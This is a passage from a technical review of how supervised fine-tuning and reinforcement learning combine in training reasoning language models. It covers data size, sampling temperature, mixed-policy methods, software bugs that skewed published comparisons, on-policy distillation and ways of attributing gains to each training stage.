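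| Kang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Mistral-NeMo-12B, Qwen3-4B | Up to about 500,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B | Avoid many repeats and use traces of varied length |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | EvoLM-4B, Qwen3-8B | For EvoLM-4B, 2 or 32 passes over the same math examples | Stop after moderate training, or repair the model |

What the base model had already learned seems to matter more than its size. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the studies cover similar sizes. Llama 3.2 3B, which gained most from heavy SFT, was close in size to Qwen3-4B, which gained little or nothing from most SFT.

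The source of the traces can't explain it either, because Ding and colleagues and Kang and colleagues used similar ones. Zeng and colleagues, however, used short solutions instead of long reasoning traces, which may explain why longer SFT did more harm in their experiment.

Data size best explains why the studies' results differ. "More SFT" can mean either more examples or more passes over the same ones. A model can train on 889,000 traces for a long time before it starts to memorize them, but EvoLM-4B made 32 passes over a fixed set, which was ample time to memorize it. Ding and colleagues also found that severe overfitting damages RL. So the studies mostly agree that SFT should stop soon after held-out loss stops falling, and that more varied data delays that point.

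Held-out loss is a less reliable way to choose between datasets. Ding and colleagues report that a lower minimum loss goes with a higher ceiling, with a correlation of −0.90 for Qwen2.5-7B, but they tested only a few datasets. The comparison also favors whichever dataset looks most like the held-out traces, which is why Kang and colleagues avoided it.

These studies also don't show that every model needs heavy SFT. Misra and colleagues got good results on grade-school math after SFT on only eight examples, because their model mainly needed to learn a format. Large SFT datasets make more sense when the base model can't yet do the reasoning.

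### Do weaker starting points catch up?

The details of SFT would matter much less if RL eventually brought every model to the same level. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) tested whether this happens. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven datasets of increasing size, from 36,000 to 2.2 million math and coding traces, all generated by DeepSeek-R1.

They then ran the same math RL on the fifth and seventh versions. The gap between the two shrank from 6.6 points to 1.6 on AIME 2024 and from 5.5 to 1.6 in coding.

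A comparison with DeepSeek's own distilled model, which has the same base, was less encouraging. Nvidia had already trained that model with the same RL recipe to make AceReason-Nemotron 1.0. The table shows scores before and after the full recipe.

| Test | Nvidia's SFT model | DeepSeek's distilled model | Gap before RL | Gap after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 62.0% → 72.6% | 55.5% → 69.0% | 6.5 | 3.6 |
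| AIME 2025 | 48.4% → 64.8% | 39.0% → 53.6% | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 48.8% → 57.2% | 37.6% → 51.8% | 11.2 | 5.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 43.8% → 52.1% | 34.1% → 44.1% | 9.7 | 8.0 |

RL could only partly make up for a weak SFT stage. The model with the stronger starting point stayed ahead on every test. Its lead shrank on three of them but grew on AIME 2025, which is newer than AIME 2024 and so less likely to have leaked into the training data.

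Liu, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia conclude that a stronger SFT model gives a better final model as long as RL is done well. Kang and colleagues show in *Quagmires* that high SFT scores can be misleading, but those scores came mainly from training on repeated or unusually short examples. Nvidia's stronger SFT models had trained on more problems and more solutions. When Kang and colleagues gave Mistral-NeMo-12B more examples, its scores rose both before and after RL. A higher SFT score is therefore a more reliable sign of a better final model when it comes from better coverage of the subject.

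### Adjusting the sampling temperature

A developer can also make a model's attempts more varied without changing SFT, by raising the sampling temperature during RL. The software divides the model's scores for possible next tokens by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A higher temperature makes those probabilities more equal, so the model chooses unlikely tokens more often.

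Liu, Yang and colleagues trained the same SFT model at three temperatures during one stage of RL.

| Temperature in RL | Entropy at the start | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | About 0.15 | 64.6% | 52.4% | 50.1% |
| 0.85 | About 0.26 | 67.6% | 56.8% | 52.1% |
| 1.0 | About 0.40 | 65.3% | 56.7% | 51.6% |

At a temperature of 0.6, the model explored too little, and entropy stayed below 0.2. At 1.0, it made more mistakes early on, and entropy then fell to about 0.22. At 0.85, entropy rose slowly to about 0.38. As a rule of thumb, the team recommends a temperature that keeps entropy near 0.3, measured after the temperature adjustment.

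The low setting was clearly worse, but the difference between 0.85 and 1.0 was tiny on AIME 2025. The target of 0.3 also comes from trials with Nvidia's models, so for other models it is a reasonable first guess.

### Preserving variety during SFT

Another option is to change the SFT loss so that the model stays less certain. The simplest way is to reward high entropy on every token. *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) found that a small reward had almost no effect, while a large one made the model's choices close to random. This method works poorly because many tokens should be predictable. A model benefits from having several ways to continue after "wait", but not from being unsure of a number it has just calculated.

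CurioSFT, a more selective method, keeps a slowly updated copy of the model and raises the copy's temperature, mostly at tokens where it is already uncertain. The model then learns from both the demonstration and this more varied copy. Raising the temperature doesn't change which tokens are more likely than others, so the model learns to give more probability to alternatives that were already plausible.

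The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 problems with R1's solutions and then applied GRPO. The table compares CurioSFT with ordinary SFT and three other methods meant to prevent overconfidence.

| SFT method | Entropy after SFT | Math average after SFT | Math average after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 0.31 | 48.5% | 53.7% |
| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4% | 54.4% |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3% | 56.2% |
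| PSFT | 0.32 | 50.3% | 56.8% |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0% | 58.7% |

CurioSFT led ordinary SFT by 2.5 points before RL and by 5.0 points after it, but each CurioSFT step took about 25% longer. Its lead after RL was smaller on other models, at 2.3 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 2.0 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The table also shows why entropy is a poor target by itself. GEM had about twice the entropy of PSFT but a slightly lower score after RL. The base model's entropy was only 0.15, so ordinary SFT on R1's traces raised it overall. Low entropy is a useful warning when comparing checkpoints from one training run, but entropy doesn't reliably rank models trained in different ways.

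### Choosing the solutions

Developers can also get more variety by including several solutions to each problem. Liu, Yang and colleagues estimated that adding new problems helped SFT more than adding solutions to existing ones, though they based this on only seven datasets and on scores before RL. Extra solutions clearly helped too. The sixth and seventh datasets had similar problems, but the seventh had more solutions, which raised the AIME 2025 score from 41.3% to 49.3%.

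*Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different solutions help RL. Its program, EquivAug, turns a solution into symbols, rearranges it and checks the result. For example, it can replace a(b + c) with ab + ac. A language model then writes the new version in ordinary words. The researchers compared these versions with the original solutions, paraphrases and rejection sampling, using three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

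EquivAug gave the best score after RL with every model, on both grade-school math (GSM8K) and a logic test, but some differences were too small to mean much. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 76.95% with EquivAug and 76.87% with the original solutions, while a second test of apparently the same EquivAug setup gave 75.06%. In that second test, a limit of 5 solutions per problem worked slightly better than limits of 3, 10 or 20, but the scores differed by only about 2 points.

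The link between variety and RL was also inconsistent. On the logic test, a version of SFT that used only the final labels, with no reasoning, produced solutions with almost no variety, but with Qwen2.5-3B it still finished second of four after RL. The result for paraphrasing was more robust. On GSM8K, paraphrasing gave all three models their best SFT score but never their best score after RL, so training on reworded solutions is a poor substitute for training on different ones.

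#### Who should write the traces?

Most of the larger experiments used traces from DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B, so they provide little evidence about which teacher is best. Nvidia's results suggest that the choice of problems matters even with a similar teacher. Its SFT model and DeepSeek's distilled model were trained from the same base on DeepSeek's traces, but their scores on AIME 2025 differed by more than 9 points.

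A strong teacher may also write traces that are too long for a small model to imitate well. Liu, Yang and colleagues began RL with a limit of 8,000 tokens per attempt, which shortened the model's reasoning and lowered its AIME 2025 score from 48.4% to 44.6%. The score rose to 56.7% in the next stage, which had a 16,000-token limit, but reached only 51.8% when they skipped the 8,000-token stage. They suspect that R1's traces were too long and complex for a 7B model, and that the 8,000-token stage taught it to reason more concisely.

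Selecting the shortest traces for SFT worked badly in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. Short traces tend to come from easy problems, so selecting them removes many of the hard ones. It is probably better to keep hard problems in the SFT data and let RL shorten the reasoning later.

### Practical guidance

Nearly all of this evidence comes from math and coding, with models of at most 12 billion parameters. The table separates the better-supported advice from advice that rests on a single study.

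| Guidance | More than one study? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Don't choose a checkpoint by its SFT score alone | Yes | Kang and colleagues; Liu, Liu and colleagues; Liu, Chen and colleagues |
| Stop SFT soon after held-out loss stops falling | Yes | Ding and colleagues; Kang and colleagues |
| Add new problems before repeating old ones many times | Yes | Ding and colleagues; Liu, Yang and colleagues |
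| Keep hard problems and long traces in the data | Yes, though one study tested difficulty and the other length | Ding and colleagues; Kang and colleagues |
| Try RL without SFT if the base model already reasons well | Yes | Kang and colleagues; Zeng and colleagues |
| Compare checkpoints by pass@64 before RL | No | Kang and colleagues, with two models |
| Use a loss that preserves useful variety | No | Wang, Gu and colleagues, with three models |
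| Set the RL temperature so that entropy stays near 0.3 | No | Liu, Yang and colleagues |
| Include up to five different solutions per problem | No for the number five; two studies favor several solutions | Liu, Chen and colleagues; Liu, Yang and colleagues |
| Average an over-trained model with its base model | No | Liu, Liu and colleagues |

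## Does another order, or training on both signals at once, work better?

For math, the best evidence so far favors SFT first and RL second. Many papers in 2025 reported that combining the two in a single run worked better. But Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that software bugs had weakened the SFT results in several of those comparisons. Once they fixed the bugs, the ordinary two-stage method outperformed the combined methods on math.

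### RL first, then SFT

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, tried both orders on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives average scores on five math tests.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.0% |
| SFT | 47.3% |
| RL | 49.4% |
| SFT, then RL | 52.5% |
| RL, then SFT | 37.4% |
| RL, then SFT with a penalty on drift | 38.3% |

Running SFT after RL wiped out most of the improvement from RL and left the model about 10 points worse than one trained with SFT alone.

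Fu and colleagues explain this through entropy. After RL, the model's entropy was very low. When SFT began, entropy shot up and accuracy dropped sharply. Entropy then fell slowly and leveled off after about 90 steps. When they applied SFT to the base model instead, entropy rose briefly and then kept falling while the scores improved. They conclude that RL reduces the model's plasticity, or its capacity to keep learning. SFT that runs too long also seems to damage plasticity.

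*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) offers a simpler explanation. SFT changed the weights much more than RL did in every layer, so it may overwrite what RL taught. On this view, RL would overwrite what SFT taught if RL made the larger changes. A developer could prevent overwriting by protecting the weights that RL relies on, but that wouldn't restore lost plasticity.

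The five scores behind Fu and colleagues' 38.3% average appear almost unchanged in another table of their paper, where they are labeled as SFT with a penalty and no earlier RL, so one of the labels is probably wrong. Fu and colleagues' SFT was also weak. Limozin and colleagues' SFT averaged about 57% on the same five tests with the same base model, so a better SFT recipe might narrow the gap between the two orders.

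DeepSeek-R1's training also had an SFT stage after RL, but DeepSeek avoided this problem by going back to the base model.

### What the "non-decoupling" theorems prove

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, argue that whichever stage comes second damages the results of the first. Their two theorems are correct under their assumptions, but the conclusion depends mostly on those assumptions.

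For SFT followed by RL, they assume that the model has matched the demonstrations perfectly, that both stages draw on the same kinds of prompts, and that RL reaches its ideal target. The SFT loss then rises by

$$C(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log Z(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\left[r(x,y)\right]\right]\;\geq\;0$$

$r$, $\beta$ and $Z(x)$ mean the same as in the earlier formula for RL's target, and $y\sim D$ means that the solution $y$ is drawn from the demonstrations.

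This result isn't very surprising, because a model that matches its demonstrations perfectly already has the lowest possible SFT loss, and no later change can reduce it. A higher SFT loss also doesn't mean a worse model. Suppose 80% of the demonstrations give the right answer to a problem and 20% give the same wrong answer. A model that matches these proportions has a loss of 0.50. If RL raises the probability of the right answer to 95%, the loss on the demonstrations rises to 0.64, even though the model is right more often.

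For RL followed by SFT, Niu and colleagues assume that RL has reached a local peak in reward, that SFT moves the model at least a distance $a$ from that peak, measured by KL divergence, and that the reward falls by at least $\lambda$ per unit of distance. It follows that SFT lowers the reward by at least $a\lambda$. But this comes close to assuming the conclusion. Real RL runs often stop before reaching a peak, and good demonstrations could then raise the reward.

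They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. The SFT loss rose as soon as RL began and ended up above the base model's. When SFT followed RL instead, accuracy was about 67%, compared with about 69% for the base model. Niu and colleagues don't give the accuracy of SFT alone, so it isn't clear whether SFT damaged what RL had taught or was unhelpful on its own.

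They recommend treating SFT and RL as one joint problem, but they did not test a joint method, test reasoning, or compare final test scores between the two orders. Their work shows that the stages affect each other, but not how a developer should combine them.

### How mixed-policy methods work

During RL, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, and SFT doesn't train the model on its own attempts. Mixed-policy methods use demonstrations during RL to address both weaknesses, and differ mainly in how they use them.

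The most direct way is to add the two losses:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the RL objective with its sign reversed, so that lower is better, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on the demonstrations. With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary RL, and with a very large $\lambda$ it is nearly ordinary SFT. According to the survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues, the CHORD method gradually shifts the balance from SFT toward RL on a fixed schedule.

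SRFT, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, sets the SFT weight from the model's current entropy $H$:

$$w_{\text{SFT}}=0.5\,e^{-H}$$

The weight is about 0.41 at an entropy of 0.2 and about 0.11 at 1.5, so the model imitates less when it is uncertain. This is meant to stop unfamiliar demonstrations from disrupting it. SRFT also applies an RL loss to the demonstrations and to the model's own attempts.

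When Fu and colleagues replaced the adaptive SFT weight with a constant 1, the average math score fell from 59.1% to 55.1%. They attribute the difference to adjusting the weight for entropy. But the adaptive weight can never exceed 0.5, so the change also at least doubled the SFT weight. A constant weight of about 0.3 would have been a fairer test.

LUFFY puts an expert's solution into the GRPO group alongside the model's own attempts. If the model makes 8 attempts at a problem and all of them fail, ordinary GRPO gets no training signal. Adding one correct expert solution provides one. The mean reward of the nine is then 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.31, so the expert solution gets an advantage of about +2.83 and each failed attempt gets about −0.35.

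GRPO is designed for text that the model wrote itself, so training on an expert's solution requires a correction. The usual one divides the model's probability for each token by the probability the text's source gave it. Fu and colleagues note that researchers often set the expert's probability to 1 for convenience. The correction then equals the model's probability $p$, and the resulting update is proportional to $p(1-p)$. A token with a probability of 1% gets only about a ninth of the update that a token with a probability of 90% gets, so the model learns little from the unfamiliar parts of the solution.

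LUFFY therefore replaces $p$ with $p/(p+c)$, where $c$ is a small constant. With $c = 0.1$, the 1% token gets about nine times the push of the 90% token, which is close to the ratio in SFT. So LUFFY's expert term behaves more like imitation than you would expect from its place in the RL group.

The other three main methods focus on hard problems. ReLIFT alternates between RL and SFT, collecting expert solutions to problems the model fails during RL and running an SFT update once it has enough of them. HPT uses SFT on a problem if every attempt at it fails, and GRPO otherwise. Prefix-RFT gives the model the opening of an expert solution, which makes success more likely, and has the model finish the reasoning.

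Fu and colleagues also give a general argument for using a single stage. They tracked how far each model's predictions moved from the base model's and found that SFT moved them a long way, then RL moved them partly back, which looks like wasted effort. In a preliminary trial, training on the sum of the two losses was also more efficient than SFT followed by RL. In their main comparison, SRFT averaged 59.5% on the five math tests, against 54.5% for the two-stage method.

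### Two bugs in the comparison

These claims depend on the two-stage method having been tested fairly. Limozin and colleagues found that it often wasn't, because several papers used LUFFY's SFT setup, which contained two bugs, or copied the SFT scores LUFFY reported.

The more serious one was in DeepSpeed, a software library for training large models. It affected a common way of saving memory:

1. A full batch of examples often doesn't fit on a GPU, so the software splits it into micro-batches. It calculates a gradient for each and adds them up.
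2. The optimizer, which turns the total gradient into changes to the weights, can run on the computer's main processor to free up GPU memory. The software then has to copy the gradients across.
3. The copying instruction was in a part of the code that ran only for the first micro-batch.
4. The GPU added up the later gradients correctly, but the optimizer never received them.

With 8 micro-batches per update, for example, the optimizer would use only one-eighth of the data. The software gave no error message, and training still appeared to work. The bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024 and could affect any framework that used DeepSpeed in this way, including TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory. DeepSpeed has since accepted Limozin and colleagues' fix.

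The other bug was that OpenRLHF averaged the mean losses of small batches without weighting them by the number of tokens in each batch. Suppose one batch has 1,000 tokens and a mean loss of 0.5, and another has 9,000 tokens and a mean loss of 0.3. The correct average is 0.32, but the average of the two means is 0.40, because each token in the short batch counts nine times as much as one in the long batch.

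Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs one at a time and ran SFT three times with each version. The scores are averages over five math tests and MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3% |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1% |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4% |
| Both fixed | 54.0% |
| verl, a separate framework | 53.8% |

The close match with verl is good evidence that the repairs worked. The bugs distorted the comparison so badly because the mixed-policy methods ran on verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed. The optimizer bug therefore lowered the SFT baseline scores but not the mixed-policy scores.

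SRFT's comparison had a different weakness. Fu and colleagues trained their SFT model with a tenth of the learning rate LUFFY and ReLIFT used, and with larger batches. When Limozin and colleagues tested both setups, the SFT model scored 48.3% with Fu's settings and 53.8% with LUFFY and ReLIFT's. The higher score cut SRFT's lead over SFT alone from 7.6 points to 2.1.

### The comparison after repairs

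Limozin and colleagues then added 500 steps of GRPO to the repaired SFT model. Every method used the same 46,000 math problems, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The math scores are averages of six tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and five for Llama-3.1-8B. The "other subjects" column shows the average of three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Method | Qwen: math | Qwen: other subjects | Llama: math |
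|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 52.2% | 52.4% | 33.9% |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0% | 59.9% | 43.7% |
| SRFT | 53.2% | 62.5% | 16.2% |
| HPT | 52.7% | 59.0% | 21.5% |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8% | 58.4% | 17.0% |
| ReLIFT | 48.8% | 56.2% | 15.6% |
| LUFFY | 46.3% | 58.0% | 14.4% |

The two-stage method beat the best mixed-policy method by 3.8 points on math with Qwen and by 22.2 points with Llama. With Llama, even SFT alone beat every mixed-policy method.

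The difference between the models fits the earlier evidence that Llama's pretraining contained much less worked math. On Llama, LUFFY and ReLIFT started with almost no reward, and neither got above 30% during training. The two-stage method began RL after SFT, at a reward of about 60%. The mixed-policy methods had to teach the model basic math and refine its reasoning at the same time, and most of the model's early attempts were useless for RL.

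A long RL stage wasn't necessary either. With a higher learning rate and only 50 steps of RL, the Qwen model reached 55.6% on math and 59.2% on other subjects. The whole process, including SFT, took a little over half as much computation as LUFFY and about 40% as much as ReLIFT.

SRFT stayed ahead on other subjects, at 62.5% against 59.9%. Most of that lead came from the science test GPQA Diamond, where it scored 46.4% against 40.6%. SFT alone scored only 24.6% on that test, about what guessing among four options would give. RL recovered most of the lost accuracy, but a method without a separate SFT stage may avoid some of the loss. This is the best remaining argument for mixing the signals, though it rests on one method and one model.

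The comparison has other limits. Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each. Their LUFFY score for Qwen was lower than the 50.1% in the original paper, although even the published score would have lost. For SRFT, HPT and Prefix-RFT, they used the published scores. They could not confirm the SFT settings used in the ReLIFT and HPT papers. They also trained only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and only on math problems.

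They also point out that mixed-policy training might still help after a good SFT stage. The original papers presented their methods as replacements for the two-stage process, so there was little reason to test this combination. Testing it would be useful because demonstrations could still help with problems the model can't solve after SFT.

#### Hints instead of imitation

A newer method, *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO; Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), uses expert solutions as hints without training the model to copy them. The model first attempts each problem without a hint. If every attempt fails, the model sees part of a reference solution on the next pass through the data, and more after further failures. When it succeeds, the hint shrinks again.

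RGPO keeps a hinted answer only if it earns more reward than all the unhinted ones. It then trains the model to give that answer to the problem without the hint, so the model learns from its own wording and can't come to depend on hints.

This can work because hints make it more likely that at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem without a hint and a 20% chance with one. Eight attempts without the hint have about a 0.8% chance of including a success. Giving the hint on four of them raises that chance to 59%.

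Phan and colleagues also ran a simulation in which some reference solutions contained errors. Ordinary GRPO solved none of the hard problems, and direct training on the references reached 12.8%. RGPO reached 99.5% because it rejected hinted answers that were wrong.

With Qwen2.5-3B, RGPO averaged 26.8% on four math tests, compared with 21.1% for CHORD, 19.7% for GRPO and 18.6% for LUFFY. RGPO looks better than earlier mixed-policy methods, but it is still unclear whether it beats a well-run two-stage process, because the main comparison doesn't include SFT followed by RL on the same data.

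### Mixed results in models that read images

The two-stage method is less reliable in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures and diagrams. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, tried five ways of combining the stages in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and none beat RL alone.

| Training | Average of five tests |
|---|---|
| None | 50.3% |
| SFT | 51.4% |
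| RL | 55.1% |
| SFT, then RL | 51.4% |
| SFT on problems that the model always fails, RL on the rest | 53.6% |
| Expert openings that get shorter during training | 54.9% |
| SFT on the RL model's correct answers, plus long traces for hard problems | 54.0% |
| Weighted average of the SFT and RL models' weights | 54.3% |

SFT improved scores on the hardest questions but lowered them on the easiest, and it made answers more than ten times as long. On one test, the SFT model's answers contained "wait" about 249,000 times, while the RL model's never did. Many questions in these tests depend mainly on seeing the picture correctly, so long reasoning may add chances to go wrong. RL did not undo the long reasoning, and shortening SFT to a single pass through the data didn't help either.

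Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, got more encouraging results with four models from the same family. They measured how many points an SFT stage added to the final score on four visual math tests. For RL, they used GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every attempt gets the same result.

| Model | Score before training | SFT's benefit with GRPO | SFT's benefit with DAPO |
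|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | +3.3 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | +4.5 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | +3.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | +1.0 | −0.1 |

SFT helped the weaker models most and did almost nothing for the strongest, the only one Chen, Yu and colleagues tested. This fits the evidence from text models, where a supervised stage matters most when the model rarely succeeds without it.

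The traces probably matter too. Chen, Yu and colleagues used long traces from a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, while Yu, He and colleagues used traces from other Qwen vision models. When Yu, He and colleagues tried the other team's dataset for SFT, their model lost more of its general visual ability.

Both teams ran SFT with Llama-Factory, which had the averaging bug. Depending on their memory settings, the optimizer bug may also have affected their runs. Fixing the bugs might improve the SFT results in both studies, but the bugs alone are unlikely to explain why the teams disagree, since both used the same framework.

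SFT also seems to play a small role in other visual tasks. *Jigsaw-R1* (2025) found that an SFT cold start could weaken later RL on picture puzzles, which the model learned quickly without one. *Dissecting Post-Training* reports that SFT had a negligible effect on converting PDFs to structured text, while RL improved it substantially. These tasks need less step-by-step reasoning than competition math, so the results are weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

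### On-policy distillation

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that SFT works badly when a teacher's solutions look very different from what the model would write on its own. RL avoids this mismatch but usually gives only one reward for a solution that may be thousands of tokens long. On-policy distillation combines RL's use of the model's own solutions with SFT's use of a teacher. The model being trained, called the student, writes a solution, and a stronger teacher model scores every token of it.

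| Method | Who writes the training text | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Usually a teacher | A target for every token |
| RL | The model being trained | Usually one reward per attempt |
| On-policy distillation | The model being trained | The teacher's probabilities for every token |

A common version minimizes the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher along the student's own text:

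$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. If the student gives a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 10%, training makes the student less likely to write that token in that position. The student can learn where a solution went wrong even if all of its attempts failed, which it can't do with GRPO.

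The method requires the teacher's token probabilities, but many commercial models provide only text. The teacher also has to process every solution the student generates. If the student's attempts are very poor, the teacher's next-token probabilities may be of little use, so developers often start with a round of ordinary SFT.

Alibaba's Qwen team used this sequence for its smaller Qwen3 models in 2025, with larger Qwen3 models as teachers. The team reported better results than with RL, using about a tenth of the GPU hours. That figure doesn't include training the teachers, which had also gone through RL.

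More recent work applies similar methods to agents, which use software tools over many steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested MMOPD, which appears to be a form of on-policy distillation. It improved several skills more than training on one task after another had, and it preserved older skills better. SDFT, another method in the study, raised the score on a search task from 25.0 to 38.0 but cut a telecom customer service score from 45.9 to 21.7.

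On-policy distillation is a good choice for a developer that already has a strong reasoning model and wants a smaller one. It can't replace RL for a developer at the frontier, which has no better model to use as a teacher.

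## How can the contribution of each stage be measured?

How much RL adds to a reasoning model's ability depends on what the model had already learned, so no single figure applies to every model. The same RL can add a lot to one starting model and nothing to another. Researchers can measure what RL adds under particular conditions, but they need more trained models than most developers release, and the differences in test scores must be larger than the noise.

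### Why the gains don't simply add up

The cleanest design compares four versions of one model: neither stage, SFT only, RL only, and both. The scores in this table are invented for illustration.

| Training | Model A (strong base) | Model B (weak base) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 2% |
| SFT only | 50% | 30% |
| RL only | 30% | 2% |
| SFT, then RL | 60% | 45% |

In Model A, RL adds 20 points without SFT but only 10 points after it. In Model B, RL adds nothing without SFT and 15 points after it. The difference between the two gains is called the interaction:

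$$I=(v_{SR}-v_S)-(v_R-v_0)$$

Here $v_0$ is the score with neither stage, $v_S$ with SFT only, $v_R$ with RL only and $v_{SR}$ with both. The interaction is −10 for Model A, which learns some of the same things in both stages, and +15 for Model B, where RL can't start without SFT.

If someone insists on one number, they can average RL's two gains:

$$\phi_R=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(v_R-v_0)+(v_{SR}-v_S)\big]$$

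This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. It assigns 15 of Model A's 50-point improvement to RL and 35 to SFT. For Model B, it assigns 7.5 points to RL and 35.5 to SFT. The shares always add up to the total because the rule splits the interaction equally between the two stages. That equal split is a convention, and no experiment on Model B would show RL adding 7.5 points.

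The rule averages over the two orders in which we can count the stages, but both use the same combined model, which was trained with SFT first. Training with RL first produces a different model, which scored 15 points lower in Fu and colleagues' experiment.

Fu and colleagues report scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each combination of stages: 34.0% with neither, 47.3% with SFT, 49.4% with RL and 52.5% with both. RL added 15.4 points without SFT and 5.2 after it, an average of 10.3. The same calculation gives SFT 8.2 points. These shares hold only for this recipe, since Limozin and colleagues scored higher with SFT alone than Fu and colleagues did with both stages.

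Even the interaction between SFT and RL depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the four scores were 50% for the base model, 80% with SFT alone, 70% with RL alone and 90% with both. RL would add 20 points without SFT but only 10 after it, which looks like a large overlap. Yet it would multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 2.3 in both cases. Some of the apparent overlap between the stages may come from the test having too few hard questions.

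### What each kind of experiment can show

Few researchers train all four versions, so most evidence comes from partial designs.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scores after each stage | What each stage added on the path the developer took | What a later stage would have added without the earlier ones |
| Removing one stage | Whether the final model benefited from that stage | Whether more of another stage could have replaced it |
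| Matched compute | Which stage gives more improvement for the same cost | Whether the answer holds for larger budgets or another measure of cost |
| Synthetic tasks | What RL adds when researchers know everything the model saw earlier | Whether the result holds for ordinary text and large models |
| Comparing weights | How much, and where, each stage changed the network | Whether those changes caused the improvement |
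| Random rewards as a control | Whether the improvement depended on correct rewards | How much the earlier stages contributed |

Scores after each stage, such as those for DeepSeek-R1's checkpoints, describe only one training path. Researchers learn more by removing a stage and comparing the results, but this comparison can easily be unfair. Developers usually tune the RL settings and choose the problems for a model that has already had SFT. If a version without SFT trains on the same problems, it may fail to improve because they are too hard, even though easier ones would have worked.

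Researchers running a matched-compute experiment have to decide what to match. Ren and colleagues gave SFT and GRPO the same number of updates, which leaves out the compute used to generate attempts for RL and to run the teacher model for SFT. Zhang and colleagues were more careful, converting RL compute into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens.

Comparing weights is the least direct way to measure each stage's contribution, because the learning rate also affects how far the weights move, as it did in Rajani and colleagues' experiment.

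A control run with random rewards can show whether an improvement from RL comes from the rewards or just from the extra training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, taught models to reason in Greek with SFT and then applied RL to one of them. After SFT, 24% of that model's answers ignored the requested format. RL with correct rewards cut this to 2.5%, while the same training with random rewards did not reduce it, so the improvement must have come from the rewards. The team had registered its predictions before the RL run, and one of them failed because RL made the model only 9.1 points more likely to obey an instruction to think in English, which was below the target.

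### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Ettinger and colleagues published scores for Olmo 3 after SFT, after preference tuning and after RL. They also continued the 32B model's RL run from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The table gives percentage scores for the 32B model.

| Test | SFT | Preference tuning | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
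| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| OMEGA (math) | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| GPQA | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

On AIME 2025, RL added 1.8 points in its first 750 steps and another 5.6 in the next 1,550. Its contribution at the first release was therefore about a quarter of its contribution at the second. The team stopped at 2,300 steps because it ran out of computing power, though performance was still improving.

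Most of the coding improvement after SFT came from preference tuning rather than RL. This is even clearer in the 7B model, whose LiveCodeBench score rose from 67.8% to 75.1% with preference tuning and then to 75.2% with RL.

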